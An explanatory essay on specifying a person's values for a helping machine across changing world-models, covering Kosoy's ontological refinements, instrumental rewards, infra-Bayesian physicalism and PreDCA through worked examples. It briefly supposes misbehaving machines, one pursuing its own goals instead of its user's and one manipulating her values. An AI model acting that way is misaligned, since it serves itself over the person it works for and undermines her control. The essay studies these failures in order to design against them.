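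Philosophers commonly identify a proposition with the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If a name refers to the same thing in every possible world, both sentences express the same proposition, and Mara would have to give it two desirabilities at once. Jeffrey's theory can avoid this by assigning desirabilities to sentences instead, since its mathematics works equally well for them. List (2024) similarly sketches a way to model different degrees of belief in the two sentences without giving up the laws of probability, in *Probabilistically coherent credences despite opacity*.

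A nurse who knows who Lind is should treat his recovery as worth 10 to Mara, not 2.8, because the lower number reflects only her ignorance and would disappear if she learned the truth. But in the case of the swapped infants, learning the facts doesn't settle which description she cares about. In both cases, a helper who takes her ratings of sentences at face value may serve her badly. Mahtani (2024) raises a related point in *Names that contain multitudes* about public policy, where a decision's expected effects on people depend on how policymakers name them.

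### A fixed ontology with changing theories

Kosoy thinks it is possible to solve the ontology problem and keep the utility function (infra-Bayesian physicalism is another of her attempts). She sketched one way in her review of Wentworth's post. It requires three things:

- The ontological model contains states described in the person's own terms and a reward r for each state. For each state and action, it allows a whole set of probability distributions over what happens next and what she observes.
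- Each hypothesis about the world has its own, usually finer, states and its own dynamics.
- Each hypothesis also has an interpretation map ι, which assigns every one of its states to a state of the ontological model. After translation by ι, its starting state must match the model's, and its predictions must be among those the model allows.

Kosoy calls such hypotheses refinements of the ontological model. The reward of a state s in any hypothesis is r(ι(s)). Each hypothesis includes the translation ι from the start, whereas de Blanc's agent had to find a translation from new states to old ones after its old model had failed.

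Suppose Mara's brother is ill this winter. Her ontological model has the states "well", with reward 1, and "ill", with reward 0. Whatever she does, the model allows any chance of recovery by spring between 0.1 and 0.95, and it places no restriction on letters. She can pay for medicine or for a stay in a warmer climate, and she considers two hypotheses about his illness.

| Hypothesis | Her probability for it | States that ι maps to "well" | States that ι maps to "ill" | Chance of recovery with medicine | Chance of recovery in a warmer climate |
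|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.7 | Few bacteria | Many bacteria | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Immune disorder | 0.3 | Remission | Flare-up, organ damage | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Her expected reward in spring is

- with medicine: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- in a warmer climate: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

so she buys the medicine. If a blood test then gives a result that is four times as likely with an immune disorder, the probability of that hypothesis rises to 0.63. The warmer climate is now worth about 0.75 and medicine about 0.55, so she changes her plan. She has moved from a theory about bacteria to one about the immune system, but her utility function is the same as before.

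The ontological model has to be loose for this to work. If it fixed the chance of recovery at 0.5 whatever Mara did, every hypothesis would have to agree, and she could never learn that one treatment was better. Kosoy takes the sets of distributions from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and choice in which an agent maximises the worst-case expectation over such a set. Demski asked whether someone who reasoned this way would be afraid of every scientific experiment, since an intuitive picture of physics doesn't rule out disaster under strange conditions. With only the ontological model, Mara would have no reason to prefer either treatment, because the worst case is 0.1 for both. Kosoy answered that the person weighs refinements, which are more definite than the model. The two in the table are definite enough that Mara needs only ordinary probabilities.

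### How loose should the fixed model be?

Suppose a new drug always cures the brother's illness. Mara's model only includes recovery rates up to 0.95, so she can't consider the true rate of 1. However many patients recover, she has to attribute part of the result to luck. This is a milder version of the problem with AIXI-atomic, which could consider only universes made of classical atoms.

She could avoid this by letting the model allow every probability from 0 to 1, but then it would hardly constrain the interpretation map. The model would also allow a map that labels him "well" when he has many bacteria and "ill" when he has few, as long as that map matched the starting state. As with the swapped map in de Blanc's method, no observation can reveal the mistake. If Mara starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the sensible map, the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a thousand letters. Much therefore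 depends on choosing an initial model that is loose enough to include true theories but tight enough to exclude perverse readings of them. Kosoy lists as an open question what an agent can be sure of learning when no observation can distinguish between hypotheses.

Ines's ghosts show a different weakness. Suppose that in her ontological model, ghosts are content after someone burns incense and restless otherwise. A purely physical hypothesis can satisfy this model if its states include a record of whether anyone has burned incense lately. The map sends "burned" to "content" and "not burned" to "restless", which preserves all the required relations. Ines could then accept modern physics completely and still burn incense for ghosts, even though the ghosts in her model would now correspond only to that record. To avoid this, her model would have needed a state for "there are no ghosts" before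 she had any doubts about them.

When Demski pressed Kosoy on where the ontological model comes from, she said that if she cares about people, her utility function must include some model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters. She didn't claim that anyone could write it down. Demski thought people's values move too freely between ontologies for any single hypothesis to capture them, and that combining, for example, the values of an economist and a hippie takes philosophical work that may never end. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent. She would treat them as changing over time and have a machine learn how they change. This is sensible, but it means the fixed model describes an ideal agent better than it describes Mara.

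### Pursuing what one never perceives

Even if Mara's utility function is well defined, she may be unable to learn how to satisfy it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents that want things they don't directly observe, such as a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa and doesn't see whose life she saves.

In her simplest example, learning is impossible. Each month Mara chooses between two treatments for her brother. One always makes him well and the other always makes him ill, but she doesn't know which is which, and no news ever reaches her. If both possibilities are equally likely, she can expect an average reward of 1/2 whatever she does, while someone who knew the facts would get 1 every month after the first. Her regret therefore stays close to 1/2 a month forever.

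Kosoy shows that replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given what Mara has observed, leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged but gives the wrong regret. In the example, the expected value is always 1/2, so the informed person would also score 1/2 and Mara would seem to have missed nothing.

To get a problem that agents can learn to solve, Kosoy makes the reward depend on instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of everything the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Two situations are the same instrumental state if no course of action could ever reveal a difference between them. An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each state. It must be continuous, and the reward of a mixture of states must be the average of their rewards, because no observation could distinguish the mixture from a lottery over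 them.

Kosoy proves that such functions are exactly those the agent can measure by experiment. Each one has a procedure that is certain to end and whose result, on average, equals the reward of the state in which it began. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. She imagines an agent that wants a closed box to contain paperclips and can change what is inside by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery inside move wildly and ruins the paperclips. So it has to look often enough to learn what the levers do and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

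An instrumental reward function lies between the experience function and the world function. If Mara could discover a forgery by travelling to see her brother, genuine and forged letters belong to different instrumental states, and she can value them differently even if she never makes the trip. But if no action could ever expose the forger, both cases must have the same reward. The function therefore can't represent her preference for a living brother over a permanently undetectable deception.

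It also can't easily represent what she wants for him after her death. Kosoy notes that if an agent receives the same blank observation forever after it dies, all its deaths are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. A robot bodyguard with such a reward would have no reason to care whether its sacrifice saved anyone. Kosoy suggests letting rewards after death depend on unobservable facts and having the agent rely on an adviser's judgement about them, but leaves the proof for later work.

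For agents that can check, she derives a limit on regret. It applies when the agent sees the state of the world completely but doesn't know what the state means. For example, a robot that has to sort balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but has to find out by experiment which metal is heavier. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, which is close to 1 if the agent is patient. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

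∛(K · (1 − γ) · ln(1 / (1 − γ))).

K is larger when experiments take longer, a bad starting position reduces reward more, or the possible reward functions are more varied. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, the part of the formula without K is about 0.36. It falls to 0.10 for 10,000 steps and 0.024 for a million. A patient agent can therefore get close to the reward of one that knew everything from the start. The result requires every mistake to be reversible, so it doesn't cover cases where the wrong treatment kills the brother.

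Instrumental rewards depend only on observable consequences, so they apply in every ontology without translation. But Mara states her wish in terms of a brother, not experiments. Kosoy leaves open how to extend a reward from one ontology to all instrumental states, but suggests choosing the extension with the shortest description. She sees no reason to expect de Blanc's method to satisfy the requirement about mixtures.

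### Whose beliefs should a helper use?

Demski thinks a machine that helps Mara should use her prior, the probabilities she assigns before considering the evidence, as well as her utility function. The machine could use its own beliefs instead, which may be better informed, but from Mara's point of view the best plan is the one with the highest expected utility according to her beliefs. If a machine's beliefs included the claim that the moon is made of blue cheese, she would have no reason to trust its plans, even if it used exactly her utility function.

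Suppose a machine starts out 80 per cent confident that Mara's brother has an immune disorder. It will choose the warmer climate over medicine, even though by Mara's estimate the climate is worth 0.62 and medicine 0.68. If its confidence comes from evidence that Mara would accept, the machine would reach much the same conclusion by starting from her prior and updating on that evidence. Using her prior therefore does no harm in that case, and it protects her when the machine's confidence isn't based on such evidence.

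Jeffrey's theory provides another reason to learn the two together. Both descriptions of Mara in the earlier table gave "he is well" a desirability of 10. A helper that took the probabilities from one description and the desirabilities from the other would get

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 4 = 8.8,

which matches neither.

Kosoy agreed with Demski but saw a puzzle. If Mara already acts almost optimally according to her own prior, a machine that uses the same prior seems unable to do any better. Her solution is that the machine can see and do things that Mara can't. Say it can order the blood test before choosing a treatment. The result that points to an immune disorder has a probability of 0.8 if he has one and 0.2 if he has an infection. Choosing the climate after that result and medicine after the other gives an expected reward of

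(0.7 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.286 + 0.472 ≈ 0.76.

Letting the machine decide is worth 0.76 by Mara's own beliefs, compared with 0.68 if she decides without the test. Kosoy treats greater intelligence the same way, by counting a programmable computer as one of the machine's instruments. The machine can run calculations that Mara could not and update her prior on the results, which in effect gives it a richer set of hypotheses.

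Many readers disliked the idea of a machine that adopts human beliefs, since people are often badly wrong. Demski answered that he meant the prior a person would endorse on reflection, not the one a scientist could extract from her brain or behaviour. The distinction matters most for things she has ruled out completely. If Mara assigns zero probability to the infants having been swapped, a machine that uses her actual prior will agree with her that the DNA laboratory is lying, however many tests it orders. It can do better only if she would admit, on reflection, that hospitals sometimes make mistakes.

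## Can utility range over the computations the universe runs?

In Kosoy's refinement model, every hypothesis about the world includes a map from its states to the person's concepts. In late 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that doesn't use such maps. In this theory, an agent has a loss function (a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better) that depends on which computations the universe runs. If Mara wants her brother to be well, then on this theory she wants the universe to run the program that amounts to her brother living in good health.

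Kosoy and Appel object to translation maps because these maps make silly hypotheses look simple. One example is the hypothesis that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all paperclips are red. In the language of physics, this hypothesis is enormously long because it has to define red paperclips as arrangements of quantum fields. But if a hypothesis already includes a translation from fields to paperclips, adding the claim takes only a few words, and an agent that favours short descriptions will give the claim far too much probability.

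Agents that describe the world through their own observations have the same problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan 2022), Kosoy gives the example of a towel thrown over a robot's camera. "All my pixels are black" is a short description for the robot, so it will take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever its pixels go black.

### Computational universes and physical states

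A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about mathematics and physics. The mathematical part uses Γ, the set of computational universes. Each element of Γ assigns an output to every program on some finite list. If the list has ten programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 elements, and at most one of them assigns every program its actual output. Some programs never halt and so have no output, but each element of Γ still assigns them one. This is harmless because no observation could contradict it.

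The physical part uses a set Φ, whose elements describe whole histories of the physical universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one can describe the universe in atoms and another in quantum fields. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y comes from Γ and x from Φ. The agent judges each plan by the worst distribution in the set. The two parts have to be linked. If someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the number on the screen, which is part of x, should match the value y gives for 7 × 9.

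### When does a universe run a program?

Marcus Ogren, who has developed the theory further with his wife, Kosoy, uses the product of 7 and 9 to explain what it means for a universe to run, or "instantiate", a computation. Let α be the set of all computational universes that are consistent with the physical history of the world. If every element of α gives 63 as the product, the universe has run that computation. If one element gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has ever multiplied the two numbers in their head or on a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. A universe can also run a computation partially, for instance when its physical history settles that the answer is odd but not which odd number it is.

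Kosoy and Appel derive α from a hypothesis using a procedure they call the bridge transform. It compares how the physical world would look if a program gave one output with how it would look if the program gave another. The universe certainly runs the program if the two cases have no physical state in common.

Suppose a program B represents Mara's brother reading her latest letter, and outputs 1 if he decides to answer and 0 if he doesn't. If B outputs 1, a reply reaches Mara with probability 0.9, because the post loses one letter in ten. If B outputs 0, a reply still reaches her with probability 0.2, because a friend of his sometimes writes in his name. A hypothesis that describes only whether a reply arrives gives a total variation distance of

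½ · (|0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8|) = 0.7

between the two cases. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for a single program with two outputs, the probability that the universe isn't running it can be at most 1 minus this distance. So the universe runs B with a probability of at least 0.7. If a forger writes all the letters without consulting him, replies arrive equally often whatever B outputs. The distance is then zero, and the letters are no evidence that anything is running her brother.

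A forger might simulate the brother in enough detail to work out exactly what he would have written. The letters would then depend on B's output, and under the bridge transform the universe would count as running B after all. One of the main difficulties for the theory is whether Mara should be content with that.

The general definition covers many programs at once. In the simplest case, where probabilities play no part, the transform allows the combination (y, α, x) if y belongs to α and the hypothesis allows the physical state x together with every element of α. When probabilities do play a part, the hypothesis must still allow what remains after one applies any rule for replacing elements of Γ and drops the results that fall outside α.

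This test is why the theory needs sets of probability distributions. An ordinary Bayesian who is certain that 7 × 9 is 63 has no view on how the world would look if it were 42, so the test has nothing to compare. Kosoy says that for such an agent the transform implies, roughly, that every program is always running.

### One domain for every agent

The loss function has the form L(y, α), where y is an element of α. It depends on what the programs output and on which of these facts the physical world reflects. Mara's observations don't appear in it, so she can care about a brother who never writes or about a stranger in Mumbai. Kosoy's instrumental rewards had to be the same for a living brother and a permanently undetectable deception. Here the loss can differ between them, because the universe runs her brother in one case and may not in the other. Mara can therefore prefer one case even though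 she still can't tell which she is in.

Mara and a machine that serves her have different senses and ways of acting, so a utility function over her observations has a different domain from one over the machine's. If both use losses of the form L(y, α) over the same programs, the machine shares her goals exactly when the two functions are equal. Selfish goals are an exception, because Kosoy and Appel allow the loss to refer to the agent's own source code. This makes "my happiness" and "Alice's happiness" different goals even for Alice. If a designer copied one of Mara's selfish goals word for word into the machine, the goal would refer to the machine's source code, and the machine would look after itself instead of Mara.

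When a theory of fields replaces a theory of atoms, the inputs to L are still outputs of programs and facts about which programs run. This is because the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, discards Φ, and only then combines the results according to the probability of each hypothesis. The real universe is quantum, however, and in 2021 Kosoy and Appel didn't know how to describe a quantum universe in this form. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that she had found a way. In her description, all quantities are measured at once, each with its usual quantum probabilities, and the correlations between them are left unspecified. She had then written out the proof in full only for simple cases, but she has since reported a solution.

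The shared domain doesn't guarantee that two agents will agree on the facts. If an agent's hypothesis assigns certainty to a claim about computations, the bridge transform treats that claim as a fact the physical world reflects. Kosoy and Appel defend this, even though a hypothesis might seem to be only the agent's opinion, on the grounds that the agent is part of the physical universe, so its memory reflects any fact it has learned. They would still like a theorem that specifies when two agents must agree about which computations are running, and they list it as an open problem.

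To state a goal about diamonds in this domain, one first picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry. The relevant programs are those that simulate this theory, and a history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the simulation of it. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice of theory as a matter of definition, since definitions that pick out the same things in our universe can pick out different things in others, as they do on Twin Earth. For human values, they imagine a loss function based on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains.

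The universe may run several such histories, each only up to some point. Kosoy and Appel's formula takes the highest loss that each history could still end with, and the agent's loss is the lowest of these. For example, if one history can end with a loss of at most 0.5 and another could still end with a loss of 0.9, the agent's loss is 0.5.

This shifts de Blanc's problem of ontological crises but doesn't quite remove it. The agent no longer has to translate its goal when physics changes, but the goal now includes an old theory, and our universe may not run that theory's programs. Classical chemistry, for example, is only roughly right. If its exact outputs make no difference to anything physical, the bridge transform gives no basis for counting them as computed by the universe, and the agent may conclude that our universe contains no diamonds. AIXI-atomic had a similar limitation, since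 its goal covered diamonds only in a universe of classical atoms.

### Why more computation can never be worse

In the 2021 version of the theory, the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that one isn't, which Kosoy describes as the theory's weirdest and most controversial feature. In the example of the letter, the hypothesis described only whether a reply arrived. A finer description would include the brother's hand on the pen, and B's output would then clearly make a difference. Any description might have a finer one behind it. Kosoy told Filan that there could be something beneath quantum fields that encodes "lots of suffering humans".

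The agent prepares for the worst case, in which a program runs whatever the agent does, so it can gain nothing by trying to stop the program. Loss functions must therefore satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which running additional programs can never increase the loss.

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe runs the red-room experience if it runs the agent's source code with the sight of a red room as input. One test is whether the world would look different if the agent responded to the red room by raising its left arm instead of its right. The universe can run both experiences, either one alone, or neither. The principle requires running both to be the best case and running neither to be the worst, though ties are possible.

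Suppose the agent likes green rooms and hates red ones. It would choose the losses in the second column below. Kosoy and Appel prove that using such a loss function has the same effect as replacing each case's loss with the largest loss among all the cases where at least the same programs run. The third column shows the result.

| What the universe runs | Loss the agent would choose | Loss it effectively acts on |
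|---|---|---|
| Green room only | 0 | 7 |
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |
| Red room only | 10 | 10 |

The agent would have been willing to give up a lot to move from "both" to "green room only", since that lowers its loss from 7 to 0. But the two cases are equal in the third column, so it won't do anything to prevent the red room.

This principle implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them, and many would choose a painless death over endless torture. Under the principle, Mara can prefer her brother healthy to ill, but she can't think any amount of suffering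 is worse for him than not existing.

Kosoy and Appel proposed several ways to deal with this. They thought it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since our ancestors had no need to be. Another possibility they raised was that the theory is wrong. A third was that nobody can be certain that death is the end, so someone who prefers death to torture may give some probability to a pleasant afterlife. This is hard to believe of the many people who prefer death to torture and expect nothing after it. The last option was to accept the odd consequences.

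Kosoy and Appel also argued that a machine with a monotone version of its user's values would usually do well. It would go wrong if the only alternatives were total destruction and something worse, but by then something else must already have gone badly wrong. It could also go wrong by creating separate worlds, some good and some bad. A machine serving several people who disagree would have a reason to do this, because it could give each of them a world. One person's world might then contain things another considers atrocities. They said this needed more careful analysis. A year later, Kosoy still thought every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

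### The conservative bridge transform

In April 2025, Ogren published a version without the monotonicity principle, crediting Kosoy with the mathematics. He calls the original procedure the liberal bridge transform because it allows that any program might be running. The new one, the conservative bridge transform, starts with the possibilities the liberal one allows and keeps only those in which the physical world reflects as few facts about computations as possible. It then adds whatever is needed to make the result a coherent hypothesis. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless there is a reason it must.

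Coherence here means that the agent can't be sure of an answer that nothing has computed. If a hypothesis allows α to contain three computational universes, it must also allow each of the three to be the correct one. An agent therefore can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe has computed it, perhaps the agent's own brain. Ogren proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis coherent in this sense, including hypotheses on which certain programs don't run. With such a hypothesis, the agent who hates red rooms can act on the losses it chose for itself.

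The change also matters for Mara's brother. Suppose a machine can either cure him, or leave him ill and run a detailed simulation in which he is healthy. The table gives the value of each case (the negative of the loss) under different rules. The first two rules satisfy the monotonicity principle.

| What the universe runs | Only the best life counts | Sum, with illness worth 2 | Sum, with illness worth −5 |
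|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy life only (cure) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A healthy life and an ill one (simulation) | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| An ill life only | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kosoy and Appel's formulas resemble the first rule, which makes the machine indifferent between curing him and simulating him. The second rule makes it prefer the simulation, because his illness adds to the total. Only the third gives it a reason to cure him, but the monotonicity principle ruled that out.

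An agent that can count a running program as bad has a reason to be careful about its own thoughts. If a machine simulated Mara's brother in prison in full detail to predict how he would cope, then on this theory it would have imprisoned him. Ogren points out that the machine can learn a good deal without such a simulation, for example by using rough rules that rule out some outcomes without determining the exact result. He adds that too much caution about running such programs could stop a machine from learning, so it may need to tolerate some risk.

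The conservative transform gives up a convenient property of the liberal one, that learning something only removes possibilities. Ogren's counterexample has one physical state and one computation, whose result could be 1 or 2. Under the conservative transform, an agent that knows nothing confidently concludes that physics has no connection with the computation. If it then learns that the result is 1, it concludes that the universe is running the computation, which it had just ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

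Nobody has shown how serious the damage is. Kosoy thinks that an agent still can't learn with confidence that a program isn't running, even though it can now form that hypothesis, and that this limits what anyone can prove. Mara's machine could act on the assumption that nothing is torturing her brother, but it could never become certain of this through observation. Ogren considers the lack of a theory of learning the largest remaining gap. Such a theory would need a definition of regret for physicalist agents and a proof that some of them keep it low. He also hopes someone will find a list of properties that only one bridge transform can satisfy, which would give a reason to trust that transform.

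Kosoy has sketched a definition of learning for these agents. Her agent first runs thought experiments on an internal computer, then writes a program that deals with the outside world. Under this definition, the agent must learn facts about computations, because learning facts about the physical universe is impossible in general when some mistakes are irreversible. The definition deliberately ignores the side effects of the thought experiments, including any harm to simulated people. Kosoy hasn't yet exhibited an agent that meets this criterion. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Kosoy and Appel, proves bounds for models that use sets of probability distributions, but these bounds don't apply to physicalist agents. Kosoy has also renamed the theory "formal computational realism", because the theory treats physical theories as meaningless without beliefs about computations,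 which most physicalists would not accept.

### Finding the user among the programs

A machine that can tell which programs the universe runs might be able to find its user among them and infer what the user wants. Kosoy proposed a protocol for this called PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"). She later developed it into physicalist superimitation, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) presents as a hypothetical way to make a machine reliably learn its user's values and act on them.

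The machine first looks for its precursors. A program H is a precursor if it could have acted so that the machine never existed. Mara qualifies if she could have decided not to switch the machine on. The definition fails when a hypothesis makes it certain that Mara switches the machine on, because supposing that she doesn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also using vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Mara's decision open.

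Next, the machine sorts the precursors into humans, irrelevant agents such as animals and earlier AI systems, and hostile agents. A hostile precursor would suggest that the machine is in a simulation built to manipulate it, so the machine discards any hypothesis that includes a hostile precursor. Kosoy admits that she has no concrete plan for building the classifier that would do this sorting, which would need at least a rough model of the human brain. To pick out Mara from everyone else who could have prevented its existence, the machine could look for the precursor with the closest causal connection to it. Mara's connection is close because she sees nearly everything the machine displays and it observes much of what she does.

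Finally, it infers her utility function, using a measure of how intelligently a program pursues a given goal:

g = −log₂ (probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as Mara at keeping her brother healthy, she scores 10 for that goal. If half of all policies do as well as she does at making forgers rich, she scores 1 for that goal. Like Oesterheld's formula, the method also has to penalise complicated goals, because for any behaviour there is some contrived goal that it pursues perfectly. If there are several users, the machine combines their utility functions.

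One attractive feature is that the machine can't gain by changing Mara's values. Her program counts as a precursor because of what she could have done before the machine existed. If the machine later persuades her to want only cheerful letters, the persuaded Mara isn't a precursor, and her wishes don't replace the earlier ones. The same rule would also ignore changes of mind that she reached on her own and would endorse, unless the earlier Mara's utility function already allowed for them. Kosoy acknowledges a related weakness, which is that once the machine is confident it has identified its user, it defers to her only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

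There may not be a single function to infer. Kosoy conjectured that an optimal policy determines the utility function behind it, apart from trivial differences. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the function in situations the agent never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that this refuted the conjecture as stated. For example, Mara would never hire a forger, so a function that gives zero to everything that follows hiring one leads to the same actions as her own. But it leaves out how she would want a machine to put things right if somebody else had hired the forger. Kosoy suggested some ways to repair the conjecture.

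Ogren thinks the protocol gives a machine an "unhackable pointer to human values", but he sees it mainly as proof that this kind of theory can produce alignment proposals, and he expects better ones. His caution seems about right, because the method depends on an unproved theory of learning and a classifier nobody knows how to build.

### Forests, diamonds and simulated lives

Even without the monotonicity principle, the theory can't express some human preferences. If the same programs run in two universes and all programs have the same outputs in both, L(y, α) gives both universes the same loss, whatever they are made of. The theory still assigns a number to each physical world, but that number doesn't depend on physical differences that leave computation unchanged, much as the experience function doesn't depend on differences that Mara can't perceive.

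Suppose Mara wants the forest behind her childhood home to survive after everyone who knew it is dead. Under Kosoy's proposal, she would choose a theory of forests and want the universe to run the corresponding program. If the theory is a simple ecological model, a small computer can run it while loggers clear the land, without changing the loss function's value. Mara could instead choose a program that tracks every cell and molecule of the forest, and simulating that would probably take far more resources than keeping the trees. But the more detail she puts into the program, the more likely some of its physics is wrong, and then the real forest may not be running it.

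Kosoy accepts that the theory doesn't distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan asked her about two universes, one running on quantum mechanics and containing a simulation of classical physics, the other running on classical physics and containing a simulation of quantum mechanics. A physicalist agent can't prefer one to the other. She thinks some people will find this objectionable and others will find it liberating, because they no longer have to say what makes something "real" rather than simulated.

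Treating a simulation like the real thing is plausible for people, less so for forests, and least of all for diamonds. A jeweller who learns that a computer is simulating a mountain of diamonds is no richer. Many would not go that far even for people, since most respondents in Rowland's survey preferred a real life to an equally happy one in the experience machine. The theory can explain part of that preference, because the machine's imitation friends may not run the programs that real friends do. Kosoy also suggests that one can value a program representing a whole society, including how its members interact. A simulated brother on a distant server would play no part in Mara's life, so a loss function defined over the two of them together could give him no weight. But if someone simulated both of them, along with everyone they know, that life would count exactly the same as the embodied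 one under the theory.

It also ignores how many times the universe runs a program. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that it is often unclear when one copy of a machine becomes two. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much harder to say if they stand side by side, or if a single server computes everything twice to guard against errors. And a computer with thicker wires surely doesn't contain more people. This is a good argument against counting copies by the amount of hardware. Still, someone might think it is twice as bad for two people to suffer through exactly the same day as for one, and no function of this form can represent that view. No two people have exactly the same experiences, so the disagreement would come up mainly for software.

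Kosoy has suggested that humans may not be physicalist agents. People resisted the idea that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and they are still confused by free will and quantum mechanics, which she thinks would not confuse a physicalist. She has therefore outlined a "transcartesian" variant, in which the machine gives its user, but not itself, a special place in the universe. Each hypothesis then includes a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and the loss can depend on these without obeying the monotonicity principle.

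The variant brings back the kind of translation map that the theory was meant to avoid. Kosoy doesn't think this would put the machine in conflict with its user, because any strange hypothesis that the map made attractive to the machine would attract the user too. A more serious problem for Mara is that the simplest form of the variant, like the experience function, can't distinguish her brother's letters from flawless forgeries. Kosoy mentions two extensions that could. One gives the user hidden rewards. The other lets the loss also depend on the universe's computations, and that part of the loss must again satisfy the monotonicity principle.

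## Can a definition point from a person's concepts to things in the world?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines Mara's goal in terms of programs, but somebody still has to specify which program counts as her brother. Similarly, a utility function over her own concepts doesn't specify the map φ from world states to her variable "my brother is well". Some researchers hope to specify this map by finding concepts that any good model of the world has to contain. Demski would instead let the person judge which helpers keep track of what she cares about. Others try to infer her concepts from what she says and does.

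### Concepts that two models must share

Babies can learn a new word from a few examples. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take this as evidence that a baby has already picked out most of the things a word might mean before she hears it. If different minds tend to pick out the same things, a machine could have Mara's concepts without copying them from her. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee that different minds pick out the same things.

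They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, but they may use different ones. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
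- Redundancy: either part alone determines Λ, or nearly does. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε for some small ε.

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a fact already known has an entropy of zero. The temperature of a gas is roughly natural over well-separated chunks of the gas. Any one chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one chunk by examining another.

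For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, with both biases equally likely. Alice flips it ten times in the morning and ten times in the afternoon, and her latent variable is the coin's bias. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. Redundancy depends on the size of the batches. The bias has 1 bit of entropy before any flips, about 0.72 bits after one flip, and about 0.065 bits after ten, so it is close to natural over two batches of ten but not over two single flips.

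Bob has no concept of bias. He predicts the afternoon's flips from the number of heads in the morning, and he makes the same predictions as Alice. If he counted eight heads, the odds are 4,096 to 1 that the coin favours heads, so anyone who knows Bob's variable can nearly always work out Alice's.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for any latent variable Bob might use, as long as it explains the whole connection between the batches. When the conditions hold exactly, redundancy makes Alice's variable a function of the morning batch, f₁(X₁), and also a function of the afternoon batch, f₂(X₂), so the two functions always agree. Given Bob's variable, the batches are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's variable must fix the value of Alice's.

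Alice can't get this guarantee without redundancy, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Either one trivially accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. So a variable that is a function of whatever Bob picks must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

When the conditions hold only roughly, the errors add up. Someone who knows Bob's variable is left with at most

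ε_med + 2 · ε_red

bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy. For the two batches of ten flips, that is 0 + 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell's example uses two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. The median of a batch is whichever side came up more often. Knowing one batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The exact bias is less redundant than the median, because 1,000 flips give it only to within about 0.03 and no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

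If the theorem applies to Mara and a machine, it provides the missing map, a function g that gives the value of her variable from the machine's variables. The machine can then score a state y of its own model as U_con(g(y)). It doesn't need a variable for her brother's health, as long as the variables it has determine the value of hers.

### Which valued things would qualify?

Translating Mara's variable into the machine's model requires only part of the definition. The proof used the redundancy of Alice's variable and the mediation of Bob's. So each of the two parts of the world must by itself nearly determine what Mara cares about, and the machine's model must explain how the two parts are connected.

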